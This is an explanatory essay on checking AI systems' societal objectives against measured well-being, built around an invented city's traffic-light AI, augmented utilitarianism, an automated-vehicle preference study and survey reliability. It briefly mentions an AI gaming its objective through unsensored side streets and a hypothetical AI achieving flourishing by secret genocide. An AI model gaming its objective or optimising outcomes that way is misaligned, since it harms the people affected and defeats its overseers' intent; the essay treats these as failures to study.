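# Checking societal objectives for AI systems against measured well-being over time

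## What it means to check a societal objective against well-being

Many AI systems choose the available action with the highest expected score, using a scoring rule written by their designers. A societal objective is such a rule for a whole society. It rates actions or outcomes by how good they are for everyone together, and a public body or a company asks an AI system to advance it. Showing that people's lives then improve takes separate evidence from a validation measure, which is an indicator of well-being or harm that the people responsible agree on in advance and later check the objective against. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) proposed such a test for an "ethical goal function", a regularly updated societal objective built from individuals' stated weights.

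The objective and the validation measure are easy to confuse because both are numbers about the public good, and the same office may well publish both. If the objective goes up, officials will be tempted to announce that the public is better off, when they know only that the software found actions with a high score. A reassuring name makes this mistake more likely. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive said the company felt responsible for making its services good for people's well-being, and it introduced a metric called Meaningful Social Interactions. Three years later, according to *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing*, the press reports known as the Facebook Files showed that many aspects of social media services still harmed users.

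### A city that hands over its traffic lights

Harnwick is an invented city of 300,000 adults. Its council buys an AI system that times every traffic light and decides when a bus gets a green light ahead of the cars. Before the launch, the council asks each resident to divide 100 points among short journeys, punctual buses, safe crossings and quiet streets, according to how much they care about each. The council combines the answers into one score. Every few minutes, the system retimes the lights to raise that score.

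A year later the council has to decide whether the objective was a good one. An engineer reports that the score has risen by 12 per cent. A pollster reports that most residents picked the new timing plan when shown it alongside the old one. A statistician reports that residents now rate their lives at 7.1 out of 10 on average, down from 7.2 just before the launch. All three could be right.

Here, success means that residents' lives go better than they would have under the old lights, by a measure the council named beforehand. Suppose the council named average life satisfaction (people's own ratings of their lives as a whole) and added questions on affect (how pleasant or unpleasant people feel at a given time) and perceived harm (whether they judge that something is damaging them or others).

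The measure should be named beforehand because, with a dozen indicators to choose from at the end of the year, something will have improved, and a council that has paid for a system has an incentive to focus on that one. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, also recommends planning early so that designers can build data collection into the delivery of a policy and learn more from it. Harnwick has only one chance to survey its residents before the lights change. If it forgets, it will have to ask people the following year how satisfied they used to be, which is a much worse way to find out.

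### The basic terms

The *objective* is the score the operators have set the system to raise. An *outcome* is something that happens to people, such as a nurse getting home before her children are asleep or a shopkeeper losing passing trade. An *indicator* is a number that can be collected and gives information about an outcome, such as the share of buses on time or the average answer to a survey question. *Aggregation* means combining many numbers into fewer. Harnwick first combines residents' points into one objective, then a year later combines their survey answers into one average. Because the first step determines whose wishes control the lights and the second determines whose lives count in judging them, a method that is fair for one may not work for the other.

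A *proxy* is an easily observed quantity that stands in for one that is hard to observe. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that an AI system's objective is always a proxy, because designers have to put an abstract goal into concrete code and end up with a single number. Harnwick has little choice but to use a proxy, because its lights change every few minutes while life satisfaction barely moves from one week to the next, so survey results come too slowly to guide each change. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) treats this difference in pace as a fundamental constraint on optimising for well-being. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, where the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers train on quicker substitutes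 such as engagement or rated helpfulness.

The validation measure is also a proxy, since a 7 on a survey form only stands in for a life going well. The check therefore compares a fast proxy with a slow one that is, one hopes, closer to what matters. Because the survey figure is a proxy, the council should keep it out of the score that the system maximises. A proxy can track its goal well enough until a system starts optimising for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Once the system works to raise the survey figure directly, the figure is no longer independent evidence.

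That leaves the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it from a group or period that the intervention did not affect, as the UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* explains. Harnwick's fall from 7.2 to 7.1 could mean that the system helped residents or harmed them, depending on the counterfactual. Suppose the largest employer closed in the spring, and the average would have dropped to 6.9 under the old lights. Then the system left residents 0.2 points better off. If nothing else changed and the average would have stayed at 7.2, the system left them 0.1 points worse off.

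In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) make this comparison part of their definition of success. They treat adoption, engagement and productivity as intermediate quantities and propose judging an AI system by its counterfactual contribution to human flourishing, relative to the resources, risks and forgone opportunities involved. They have not yet tested the framework in the field, so for now it is useful for stating the question properly.

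### From residents' values to a verdict

The same annex uses the term "causal pathway" for the steps that connect what an organisation does with the change it expects to see. Harnwick needs a longer path, because its reasoning begins with what residents value, before anyone has done anything, and ends with a judgement. In order, the path runs through residents' values, the objective, the system's behaviour, changes in daily life, survey answers, a population figure and a verdict on the objective. The council has to get across six links, and any of them can break:

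1. **Values to objective.** The questionnaire may leave out something that residents care about, such as having time to cross the road without hurrying.
2. **Objective to behaviour.** The system may raise the score in a way that nobody intended, for instance by holding traffic in side streets that have no sensors.
3. **Behaviour to daily life.** Buses may run on time and still change little, because most residents drive or because faster roads soon attract more cars.
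4. **Daily life to survey answers.** Residents may have grown used to the improvement, or may use the 0 to 10 scale differently from a year ago.
5. **Survey answers to population figure.** The people whom the new timings hurt most may not have answered the survey, or their losses may vanish in an average with other people's gains.
6. **Population figure to verdict.** The figure may have moved for a reason unrelated to traffic, so that the council credits or blames the objective for a change in rents.

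A disappointing well-being figure could result from a failure at any of several steps. The objective may have omitted something residents value, the software may have gamed a sound objective, or life may have improved without the survey detecting it. These failures call for quite different repairs. An encouraging figure is not much easier to interpret, because failures can also raise it. For example, if the survey missed night-shift workers who now sleep badly, and the city happened to open a popular park that year, both would make the traffic system look better than it is.

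The last link is especially open to doubt when the system affects only a small part of people's lives. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of a teenager whose eating habits change. The cause may be the pictures in her Instagram feed, but it may also be a breakup or a new fitness programme, which the platform cannot observe. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about conversational AI, which people use amid many other personal and social influences. Traffic lights pose much the same problem. They affect most residents a little every day, but health, money and family matter far more, so the council is looking for a small change in a figure that also depends on much larger influences.

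### Three checks that are easy to confuse

The engineer, the pollster and the statistician answered different questions, and an AI system can do well on any one and badly on the others.

The engineer carried out a performance check, which tests whether the system pursues its objective. Using the system's records, she can confirm that the timings it chose raise the score and search for places where the software exploited a gap in the sensors. This is worth doing, but a system can pass perfectly while pursuing a terrible objective. If the council had forgotten to include pedestrians in the objective, a system that pursued it flawlessly would keep them waiting at the kerb. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* is a blog post from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI. It says that virtually every AI algorithm acts to maximise some metric, and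 that the wrong metric can do a lot of harm.

An outside audit does not solve this problem if the auditors look only at the system's own score. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a theoretical study of auditing in AI governance, treats whether a better result on the audit's metric also means a better result for the community as a separate question. In its model, the auditors and the community each assign weights to several kinds of harm. If the auditors' weights are unrelated to the community's, even a consistent audit certifies nothing that the community values. The auditors can learn the community's weights only by eliciting them through surveys, deliberation or people's choices.

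The pollster carried out a preference check, which tests whether the objective predicts what people say they would choose. Harnwick could run this check before switching anything on. It would show residents pairs of timing plans, record which plan they prefer, and see whether the objective gives that plan the higher score. A good match indicates that the council translated residents' wishes faithfully into a formula, but it does not show that the residents guessed correctly what would be good for them.

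How far people's wishes differ from what benefits them is an open question in research on chatbots, which developers train partly on users' preferences between answers. Denton and colleagues object that this practice treats what people prefer in the moment as a reliable proxy for what benefits them over time, a fault they call "alignment myopia". Anderson and colleagues compare a chatbot with a therapist, who earns trust partly by refusing to accept every story a client tells. These arguments apply only partly to Harnwick. A resident spends ten minutes dividing 100 points among four aims, so there is less reason to expect momentary pleasure to distort her answer than when a user rates a flattering reply. But she still has to predict what will benefit her. She may give most of her points to short journeys and find a year later that the two minutes saved made no difference, but the noise under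 her window did.

The statistician attempted the well-being check, which tests whether pursuing the objective improves people's lives. Everything that follows is about this check. It corresponds roughly to what the UK government calls an impact evaluation, which examines what changed, by how much, and to what extent the intervention was responsible. The engineer's work would belong in a process evaluation, which covers whether an intervention is running as intended and which parts of it work. The government's guidance on these evaluations has an annex on evaluating the impact of AI tools, published by the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. Designers have tended to stop before evaluating impact. According to van der Maden and colleagues, the established methods for building human values into technology are good at identifying values and embodying them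 in a design, but offer little help in finding out whether the finished product achieves the intended effect.

The well-being check cannot replace the other two, because the council needs all three results to judge the objective itself. If the engineer finds that the software never pursued the objective, a fall in life satisfaction is not evidence against the objective. If the pollster finds that the objective misrepresents what residents want, a rise in life satisfaction may justify the new timings, but it does not support the idea of deriving them from residents' values.

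The preference check and the well-being check can disagree. Suppose that Harnwick's residents gave most of their points to safe crossings, the system slowed the traffic, and average life satisfaction dipped a little because everyone now spends longer on the road. The residents may have made a mistake, but they may also have wanted fewer injured children even if it made them less satisfied. A survey of adults' satisfaction with their own lives would capture that loss but little of the benefit. Denton and colleagues raise this worry about paternalism and argue that whoever optimises for long-term well-being must state whose welfare counts, over what period, according to which values, and how the benefits and harms should be distributed. A city should meet the same requirement. A failed well-being check refutes the claim that the objective made residents' lives better by the chosen measure,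 but does not by itself show that they lacked good reason to want what they asked for.

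## How individual values become one societal objective

Harnwick's council has its residents' points and needs a rule for turning them into a single score. In 2019, Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University and Leon Kester of the Dutch research organisation TNO worked out such a rule for their ethical goal function. The rule is part of a framework they call augmented utilitarianism.

Classical utilitarianism judges an action by whether it tends to raise or lower happiness. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) replaces happiness with any measurable goal that a society chooses for itself, with well-being as the main example. The framework is a method for working out what a society should want an AI system to do, given that goal. Despite its name, it is not a theory of right and wrong. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) describes it as a blank scaffold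 that users fill in with their own moral considerations.

### Scoring a transition instead of an outcome

A classical utilitarian function has the form U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after an action. Aliman and Kester instead score a *transition* (s, a, s′), which consists of the state before, the action, and the state after. They score it as a particular person x perceives it, so the function becomes Uₓ(s, a, s′).

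Suppose every neighbourhood in Harnwick ends up with an average journey of twenty minutes. Residents of the northern estates may have had thirty-minute journeys before, or twelve-minute ones. The council may have held public hearings on the new timings, or it may have tracked people's phones without telling them. A map of journey times would look the same in all these cases, but few residents would rate them equally. The 2019 paper on augmented utilitarianism gives a grimmer example. An AI system told to make all people flourish could carry out a secret genocide until only a few uninformed people were left, all of them flourishing. The final state scores well on any measure of the survivors' well-being. The people alive today would be horrified, but a function of the final state alone can't take their horror into account.

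A defender of outcome scoring can fairly reply that a full description of the final state would include its history, such as the eight minutes that people on the northern estates have lost. The dispute is then partly about which quantities to record. But a programmer has to choose them, and a function written over final states makes it easy to leave out where people started.

The case for including a perceiver comes from psychology. According to the theory of dyadic morality, developed by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, people condemn an act more strongly the more they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. What they see depends partly on their culture and can change as they discuss the case with others. Aliman and Kester add findings from neuroscience that feelings play some part in every moral judgement, and write the ideal score as:

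Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

Here Bₓ stands for signals from inside the person's body, Pₓ for past experience and Eₓ for what the senses pick up from the surroundings. Together with the transition, they produce a mental state, mₓ, which vₓ converts into a number. Nobody could work this out for a whole city, because each resident would have to watch and rate a film of every possible change to the lights. Aliman and Kester accept that this would not scale. For actual use, they propose a formula that is a much cruder approximation.

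### Four steps to a total

The approximation covers one domain at a time, such as traffic, and takes four steps:

1. The society agrees on a validation measure.
2. It agrees on a set of measurable parameters, called O, that people consider important.
3. Each person builds a personal utility function from some of those parameters, according to what he or she considers relevant to well-being in that domain.
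4. The society adds the personal functions together.

Residents can disagree about how much safety matters compared with speed. They only have to agree on the list of parameters, how to add up individual values, and which measure to use later to judge the result.

The first step leaves a lot open. Aliman and Kester's candidates for the validation measure include society's satisfaction with AI systems in the domain, well-being, and perceptions of harm, which are very different things. Harnwick's residents could be delighted with their traffic lights but no more satisfied with their lives, so a council that chose satisfaction with the lights would be choosing a test that is easier to pass. Aliman and Kester favour well-being as the high-level goal partly because they expect people who all live well to have more similar experiences and therefore disagree less about morality. The four steps do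 not depend on this conjecture.

The total is:

U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *n* labels a person, and the first sum runs over all N people who take part.
- *Cᵢ* is a cluster of one or more correlated parameters, and the second sum runs over the clusters. Pedestrian injuries and near misses might form one safety cluster in Harnwick. Grouping them prevents a concern from gaining weight merely because there are several ways to measure it.
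- *fᵢⁿ* is person n's preference function for cluster i. It converts the measurements into a score and can be a straight line, a curve that flattens out or a curve that steepens.
- *wᵢⁿ* is the weight that person n gives to cluster i. Each person's weights add up to 1.

The measurements in the clusters describe the transition (s, a, s′), so it does not appear on the right-hand side. The AI system chooses its action *a* from a fixed list, and legal rules can remove actions from that list regardless of their score. The body, memory and surroundings of the ideal version remain only where someone has found a measurable parameter for them, or where they influenced the weights a person chose.

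### Two timing plans for Harnwick

Suppose the council has narrowed the choice to two plans, each scored from 0 to 1 on two clusters, safety and speed. Plan A gets 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for speed. Plan B gets 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for speed. Three residents take part. A retired teacher cares mostly about safety, a nurse cares equally about both, and a courier cares mostly about speed. The courier also feels that faster traffic matters most when the roads are slow, so his preference function takes the square root of the speed score.

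| Resident | Weight on safety | Weight on speed | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Nurse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Courier | 0.2 | 0.8 (on the square root) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Total | | | 2.14 | 2.29 |

The teacher's score for plan A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The courier's is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × √0.4, or about 0.69. Plan B wins by about 0.15.

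Now suppose the teacher is nearly blind and crosses the main road twice a day, while the courier is moving to another city next month. The table would stay the same. Aliman and Kester describe the procedure as a kind of voting, in which each person distributes one vote across the clusters. Because each person's weights must add up to 1, everyone gets the same vote however much they have at stake. If the council counted the teacher's scores three times because she has more at stake, plan A would win by 3.74 to 3.61. But to justify tripling them, the council would have to compare her gains with other people's, which is a long-standing problem in economics and ethics. Equal votes avoid that problem and also prevent people from getting a bigger vote by claiming to care more.

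Residents have equal votes but somewhat unequal influence, because each contributes the difference between his or her scores for the two plans. That difference is 0.14 for the teacher, 0.10 for the nurse and 0.19 for the courier. The courier's difference depends heavily on the shape of his preference function. It would be 0.34 if the function were a straight line, and 0.46 if he squared the speed score instead of taking its root. A courier who understood the formula could therefore more than double his influence without changing his weights.

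The council has even more influence, because it draws up the scales. If it had defined speed more generously at the bottom and more strictly at the top, the same two plans might have scored 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0.4 and 0.9. Plan A would then win by 2.39 to 2.18, although neither the plans nor the residents' weights had changed. Requiring parameters to be scientifically measurable does not settle how to draw up the scale, because even after a traffic engineer measures average speed to a decimal place, someone still has to decide which speed scores a 1.

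The formula has two other limits. First, N counts only the people who take part, so Harnwick's children have no vote on the crossings they use to get to school. Aliman and Kester also allow a panel of representative experts to stand in for the public, which is cheaper but replaces residents' values with the experts' estimate of them. Second, the formula can rank only the plans on the list. Aliman and Kester acknowledged in 2022 that moral models of this kind treat the options as known in advance, while people facing a hard choice often invent a new one. Harnwick's residents, for example, might have preferred a footbridge to either plan.

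### Testing the objective by simulation and then in use

The weights in U_Total record what people believe is good for them, and those beliefs can be mistaken. The 2019 paper on augmented utilitarianism distinguishes several things that economists and psychologists call utility. Decision utility is what an observer infers from people's choices. Predicted utility is how good people expect an experience to be, and experienced utility is how good it turns out to be. Biases can make the first two differ from the third, so Aliman and Kester did not want to rely on choices, even with large amounts of data. They suggested letting people try out possible futures in virtual or augmented reality before scoring them.

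That idea became the first of their two tests. Before a system goes into use, people experience a simulation of what it would do, perhaps as a film or an audio story to begin with, and researchers track how pleasant or unpleasant they feel from moment to moment. The result, which Aliman and Kester, in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, named "artificially simulated future instant utility", is approximately:

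U_TotalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt, from t₀ to T

Iₙ(t) is how pleasant person n's feelings are at time t, t₀ is the start of the simulation, and T is its end. The integral adds up Iₙ(t) for each person over that period, and the sum adds the results across people.

Suppose the scale runs from −1 to 1 and the courier watches a one-minute simulation of plan B. He feels 0.6 for forty seconds while the traffic flows, then −0.9 for twenty seconds after a van brakes hard in front of a child. His total is 0.6 × 40 − 0.9 × 20 = 6. A dull minute of plan A, at a steady 0.2, gives 12. The weights he stated in his questionnaire favoured plan B, but his feelings during the simulations favour plan A.

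This result may not be a reliable guide for the council. If such a near miss would happen only once a year, the plan B film overrepresents it by giving it a third of the courier's time. Doubling the length of the plan A film would double its total to 24. The method therefore needs simulations of equal length that show events about as often as they would really happen, and somebody has to predict how often that is. A film also cannot show whether the courier would still notice the faster traffic after six months. Aliman and Kester call the simulated feeling only a potential constituent of future well-being.

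The form of the simulation also matters. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared simple two-dimensional drawings of traffic dilemmas with three-dimensional animations. People who saw the animations gave higher priority to physical damage and vulnerability and lower priority to preserving the car. The animations differed from the drawings in colour, movement, depth and background detail, so the experiment cannot identify which of these made the difference. Even so, a council could get different weights from the same residents depending on how it illustrated the dilemmas. The researchers also chose animation over virtual reality so that participants would watch as impartial observers and not from the viewpoint of a driver or pedestrian. That is a sensible way to ask what a car should do, but it differs greatly from the simulated first-person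 experience that Aliman and Kester had proposed, in which the person's own feelings are the data.

In the second test, the well-being check, researchers track the validation measure over time once the system is in use. This is why agreeing on the measure is the first of the four steps. Aliman and Kester compare the function's regular updates to votes in a democracy. They propose both tests but leave the first experiments to future work.

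### An ethical goal function estimated from choices

Six years later, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and two colleagues (2025) built an ethical goal function from data. They recruited 89 people on a university campus in the Netherlands, 78 per cent of them students, and excluded two after checks on attention and consistency. Each participant read 24 short descriptions of unavoidable traffic dilemmas, drawn from a pool of 30, and for each chose one of two actions for an automated car or declined both.

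The options varied on six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the injured person's responsibility for the situation, that person's age, whether the car's action was legal, and environmental harm. The researchers call the age attribute "fair innings", after the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life.

The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for inferring preferences from choices. The model assigns a coefficient to every level of every attribute, and an option's utility is the sum of its coefficients. The probability of choosing option A is e^U(A) divided by the sum of e^U for all the available options. The researchers found the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable, separately for critical scenarios, which involve severe injury or death, and non-critical ones, which involve minor injury or none.

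| Attribute and the levels compared | Critical scenarios | Non-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: severe injury → death | 0.45 → −0.70 | |
| Physical harm: none → minor injury | | 1.09 → −0.03 |
| Psychological harm: moderate distress → severe trauma | −0.99 → −1.54 | −0.53 → −1.99 |
| Injured person's responsibility: full → none | 0 → −1.89 | −0.23 → −0.72 |
| Injured person's age: over 80 → child | 0 → −1.30 | −0.48 → −0.80 |
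| Car's action: legal → severe violation | 0 → −1.87 | 0.02 → −0.99 |
| Environmental harm: minimal → high | 0 → −0.60 | −0.34 → −1.00 |

The gap between two levels determines how often one is chosen over the other. If two critical options differed only in that one caused a severe injury and the other a death, the gap of 1.15 would make the first about three times as likely to be chosen, which is roughly 76 per cent of the time. Some of the finer detail is less believable. In the critical scenarios, harming someone aged 20 to 49 had a coefficient of −1.77, so a car that applied these figures directly would hit a child rather than a thirty-year-old. The standard errors on both ages are around 0.65, so the data do not establish that order.

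One rule in the final function is based on a pilot study with ten people rather than on these choices. If one option involves severe physical harm and the other does not, the rule picks the less harmful one before the coefficients are applied. In the main experiment, the researchers never offered a severe and a non-severe option together, because they expected physical harm to outweigh everything else. They may well be right, since every participant said that a car should always take physical harm into account, but the main experiment could not test this rule, which is the most important one in the function.

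### How well the model predicted choices

The researchers tested the model's predictions with five-fold cross-validation. They fitted it on four fifths of the choices, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. Average accuracy was 63.8 per cent, ranging from 57.5 to 66.6, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two options. The result excludes the 3.4 per cent of answers in which participants declined both options. It also comes from simplified models with about 14 coefficients each, because many of the original coefficients, including some in the table above, were too closely correlated to estimate separately.

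So the model found a real but modest pattern, and the way the data was split made its task easier. Each fifth contained 417 or 418 choices, which is not a whole number of 24-question surveys, so the split must have put answers by the same person on both sides. With only 30 scenarios in the pool, the training data almost certainly also included other participants' answers to the scenario being predicted. The model could do worse on new people or new dilemmas.

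A bigger departure from the 2019 proposal is that the model in this study estimates one set of coefficients for the whole sample, whereas U_Total starts from each person's own weights and adds them up. The difference matters because agreement among participants was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29, well below the usual threshold of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues see this as genuine moral disagreement and suggest that later models should allow for it, for instance by estimating separate functions for groups of people who think alike. That seems right, and the disagreement also limits how accurate a single set of weights could be.

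Participants' choices did not always match their principles either. Many had doubts about using age, yet age affected their decisions. When asked which attributes a car should never consider, 21 per cent named legality, although breaking the law counted heavily against an option in the model. An objective built from a society's choices will sometimes include preferences that its members would reject if they saw them written down.

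The researchers plan to deal with such problems through what they call a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, citing earlier work that includes *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024). It has four connected loops. In the governance loop, regulators and the public set legal and moral limits. In the design loop, designers turn public preferences into rules for the car, and in the development loop, engineers build and verify the system. The operation loop covers what happens on the road and sends information back to the other three. Next, the researchers want to show people the car's simulated decisions and the reasons for them, and ask whether they find the decisions acceptable.

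### Why predicting choices does not show an effect on well-being

This study corresponds to the preference check, one of Harnwick's three, and even a model that predicted every choice correctly would have passed only that check. The study did not measure anyone's life satisfaction or feelings after a car had acted. Nobody rode in a car or crossed a road in front of one. Participants judged what should happen to strangers in a written story, so even a sincere answer did not have to reflect what would make the participant's own life go better. The planned simulations would be another preference check, since they would measure whether people approve of the car's decisions.

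The dilemmas also don't match what a well-being survey could detect. Very few people will ever be in a crash where an automated car has to choose whom to hit. If Harnwick licensed a fleet of these cars, any change in average life satisfaction would more likely come from shorter commutes, lost driving jobs or nervousness at crossings than from the coefficient on environmental harm. To detect any effect of the ethical part of the function, a validation measure for this kind of objective would probably have to include perceived harm, and perhaps whether people feel safe near the cars.

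The group does not appear to have published a study that measures such outcomes. Its most recent work is the doctoral thesis *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, January 2026). The thesis combines the experiments on text, images and animation with the choice model, and describes the function as feasible to integrate into cars that decide in real time. Gros validated the moral attributes by asking people for their judgements. The second test in the 2019 proposal still needs a system in use and a survey of the people who live with it.

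## Measuring life satisfaction, feelings and perceived harm

Harnwick's council chose average life satisfaction as its validation measure and added questions on affect and perceived harm. The choice matters because the same traffic lights could pass on one measure and fail on another. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of its guidelines for statisticians, distinguishes three things people can report about their own lives. Life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life or some part of it. Affect is how one feels. Eudaimonia is a sense of living well, for instance that what one does is worthwhile. A council could instead ignore such reports and measure injuries or incomes.

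### What a retest can show

Researchers often check a question by putting it to the same people twice, a few weeks apart, and correlating the two sets of answers. The usual model treats each answer, y, as a true value, y*, plus a random error, e. If the true values stay put and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation estimates

r = var(y*) / (var(y*) + var(e))

An r of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation in the answers reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise.

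Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, asked nearly 4,000 American adults several standard questions twice, on average 27 days apart. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, had 229 working women in Texas describe two Wednesdays, two weeks apart. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, tested a longer questionnaire on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (PERMA).

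| Measure | Typical wording | Retest correlation | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | "On which step of the ladder would you say you stand now?" | 0.71 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| One life-satisfaction question | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" | 0.74 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale (five statements) | "I am satisfied with my life" | 0.79 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
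| Happiness yesterday | "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" | 0.57 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| Anxiety yesterday | "Overall, how anxious did you feel yesterday?" | 0.45 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| Net affect over a day | Ratings of feelings in each episode of the day | 0.64 | Krueger and Schkade |
| PERMA-Profiler | "To what extent do you feel loved?" | 0.51 to 0.90 | Butler and Kern |
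| Household income | | 0.96 | Krueger and Schkade |

A low retest correlation can reflect real changes in how people feel rather than a bad question. People are happier on some days than on others, which probably explains part of the gap between the figures for happiness yesterday and life satisfaction. A measure with a high correlation may still respond quickly to a new system. If the new lights made every resident half a point more satisfied, the same people would still give the highest and lowest answers, and the correlation would stay the same. Retests therefore don't show how fast a measure responds, so estimates of that have to come from the question's wording and from what the system changes in people's lives.

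Random error also matters less for a city's average than for one person's score. Suppose that Harnwick's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the council surveys 2,000 residents before the launch and a different 2,000 afterwards. The margin of error on the change in the average is about 0.12 points, so a fall from 7.2 to 7.1 could be chance. If the question has a reliability of 0.74, replacing it with a perfectly reliable one would reduce the margin only to about 0.11. Surveying 5,000 people each time would reduce it to 0.08. Krueger and Schkade likewise concluded that these measures are probably reliable enough to compare group averages.

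Noise is a bigger problem when the council looks for links between residents' circumstances and their answers. The Texas study found a reliability of 0.59 for life satisfaction. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 with a perfectly measured quantity would appear as 0.23.

### Life satisfaction

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. A survey with room for only one question on well-being should use this one. It should come near the start, because earlier questions about health or money could affect the answers. The Cantril ladder is a similar question in which people imagine a ladder, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they are on.

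Both questions are about life as a whole, so a resident can sensibly answer 8 in a bad week. In *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2018) used long-running panels to put the reliability of single life-satisfaction questions at roughly 0.67 to 0.75. He also reported a study in which people answered the same question at the start and end of a one-hour interview. The two answers correlated at only 0.62, although nobody's life can have changed much in between. Combining several questions gives more stable scores. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, scores on the five-statement scale correlated at 0.66 over six years, and the correlation for each single statement was lower.

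The new lights could change these answers only by changing someone's life enough to change how they judge it overall. For most residents, that would probably take months, if it happened at all. The lights could more directly affect answers to a question about one part of life. For example, the OECD has a question on satisfaction with "the amount of time you have to do the things that you like doing", which a shorter commute might change within weeks. Such questions can also be more reliable. In the Texas study, satisfaction with home life had a retest correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for life as a whole.

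The OECD modules also include a question about how satisfied people were a year ago. A council that didn't run its survey before the launch can use this question as a fallback, but answers from memory are less consistent. Kapteyn and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.59 when people rated where they had been on the ladder five years earlier, compared with 0.71 when they rated where they were at present.

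### Feelings during the day

Life satisfaction depends on reflection, so someone may rate their life highly even if their daily journeys irritate them. To measure feelings during such activities, researchers can prompt people by phone several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. This method, known as experience sampling, relies less on memory than other methods, but it is expensive and burdensome for participants.

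The day reconstruction method is cheaper, though still not cheap. The women in the Texas study divided the previous day into episodes, such as driving to work or cooking dinner, and rated their feelings in each. Krueger and Schkade then calculated net affect by subtracting the average of three negative feelings (tense, depressed and angry) from the average of three positive ones (happy, affectionate and calm), giving longer episodes more weight. Each session took 45 to 75 minutes, and each woman received $150 for the two sessions.

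From the same diaries they calculated a U-index, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. Suppose a Harnwick nurse is awake for 16 hours and her strongest feeling is negative for two of them, including a tense half-hour drive. Her U-index is 12.5 per cent. If the new lights make the drive calm, it falls to 9.4 per cent. The effect could appear on the first morning, and the diary would link it to the drive, which a question about life as a whole could not do.

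The quickest method is to ask about yesterday. In the OECD module, people rate from 0 to 10 how much of the day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad. Anyone's yesterday may have been unusual, so the module needs at least 2,000 respondents and preferably 5,000. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey, asks how often people felt angry, worried, happy or sad in the past four weeks. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reports a correlation of 0.54 between answers given four to seven weeks apart in a small retest. The four-week window evens out unusual days, but answers would take about a month to fully reflect the new lights.

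The order of survey questions can change what the answers mean. Kapteyn and colleagues asked people how happy they had been the previous day right after asking about life satisfaction, and in their analysis the happiness answers grouped mainly with life satisfaction. Some respondents may still have been judging their lives as a whole. Positive and negative feelings also formed separate groups, so a drop in stress may not show up as a rise in happiness. Harnwick should therefore ask about both kinds of feeling.

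Measuring feelings instead of life satisfaction could reverse the verdict on an AI system. In their data, income had a strong positive relation to life evaluation but no consistent relation to how people had felt the day before. The contrast was similar in the Texas study. An AI system that mainly made people richer might therefore raise their life satisfaction without changing their feelings, while one that mainly made their journeys calmer might improve their feelings without changing their life satisfaction.

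### Flourishing scales

Some people think a good life involves more than satisfaction and pleasant feelings. Aliman and Kester give PERMA as an example of a scientific definition of well-being that a society could aim for. The PERMA-Profiler has 15 core questions, three for each of PERMA's five parts, and eight more on matters such as loneliness, health and negative emotion. One engagement question is "How often do you lose track of time while doing something you enjoy?"

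The retest correlations of Butler and Kern's scale range from 0.51 to 0.90, partly because the samples differed. The 0.90 is for relationships over two weeks, among the 45 people in one study who answered again. The 0.51 is for engagement over 12 weeks, among Harvard students taking a positive psychology course, some of whom did an exercise between the two tests that was meant to raise their well-being. Butler and Kern had not directly tested how the scale responds to such interventions and recommended doing so. Most of its questions begin with "in general" or "how often", so it would probably respond to new traffic lights as slowly as life satisfaction does, or more slowly.

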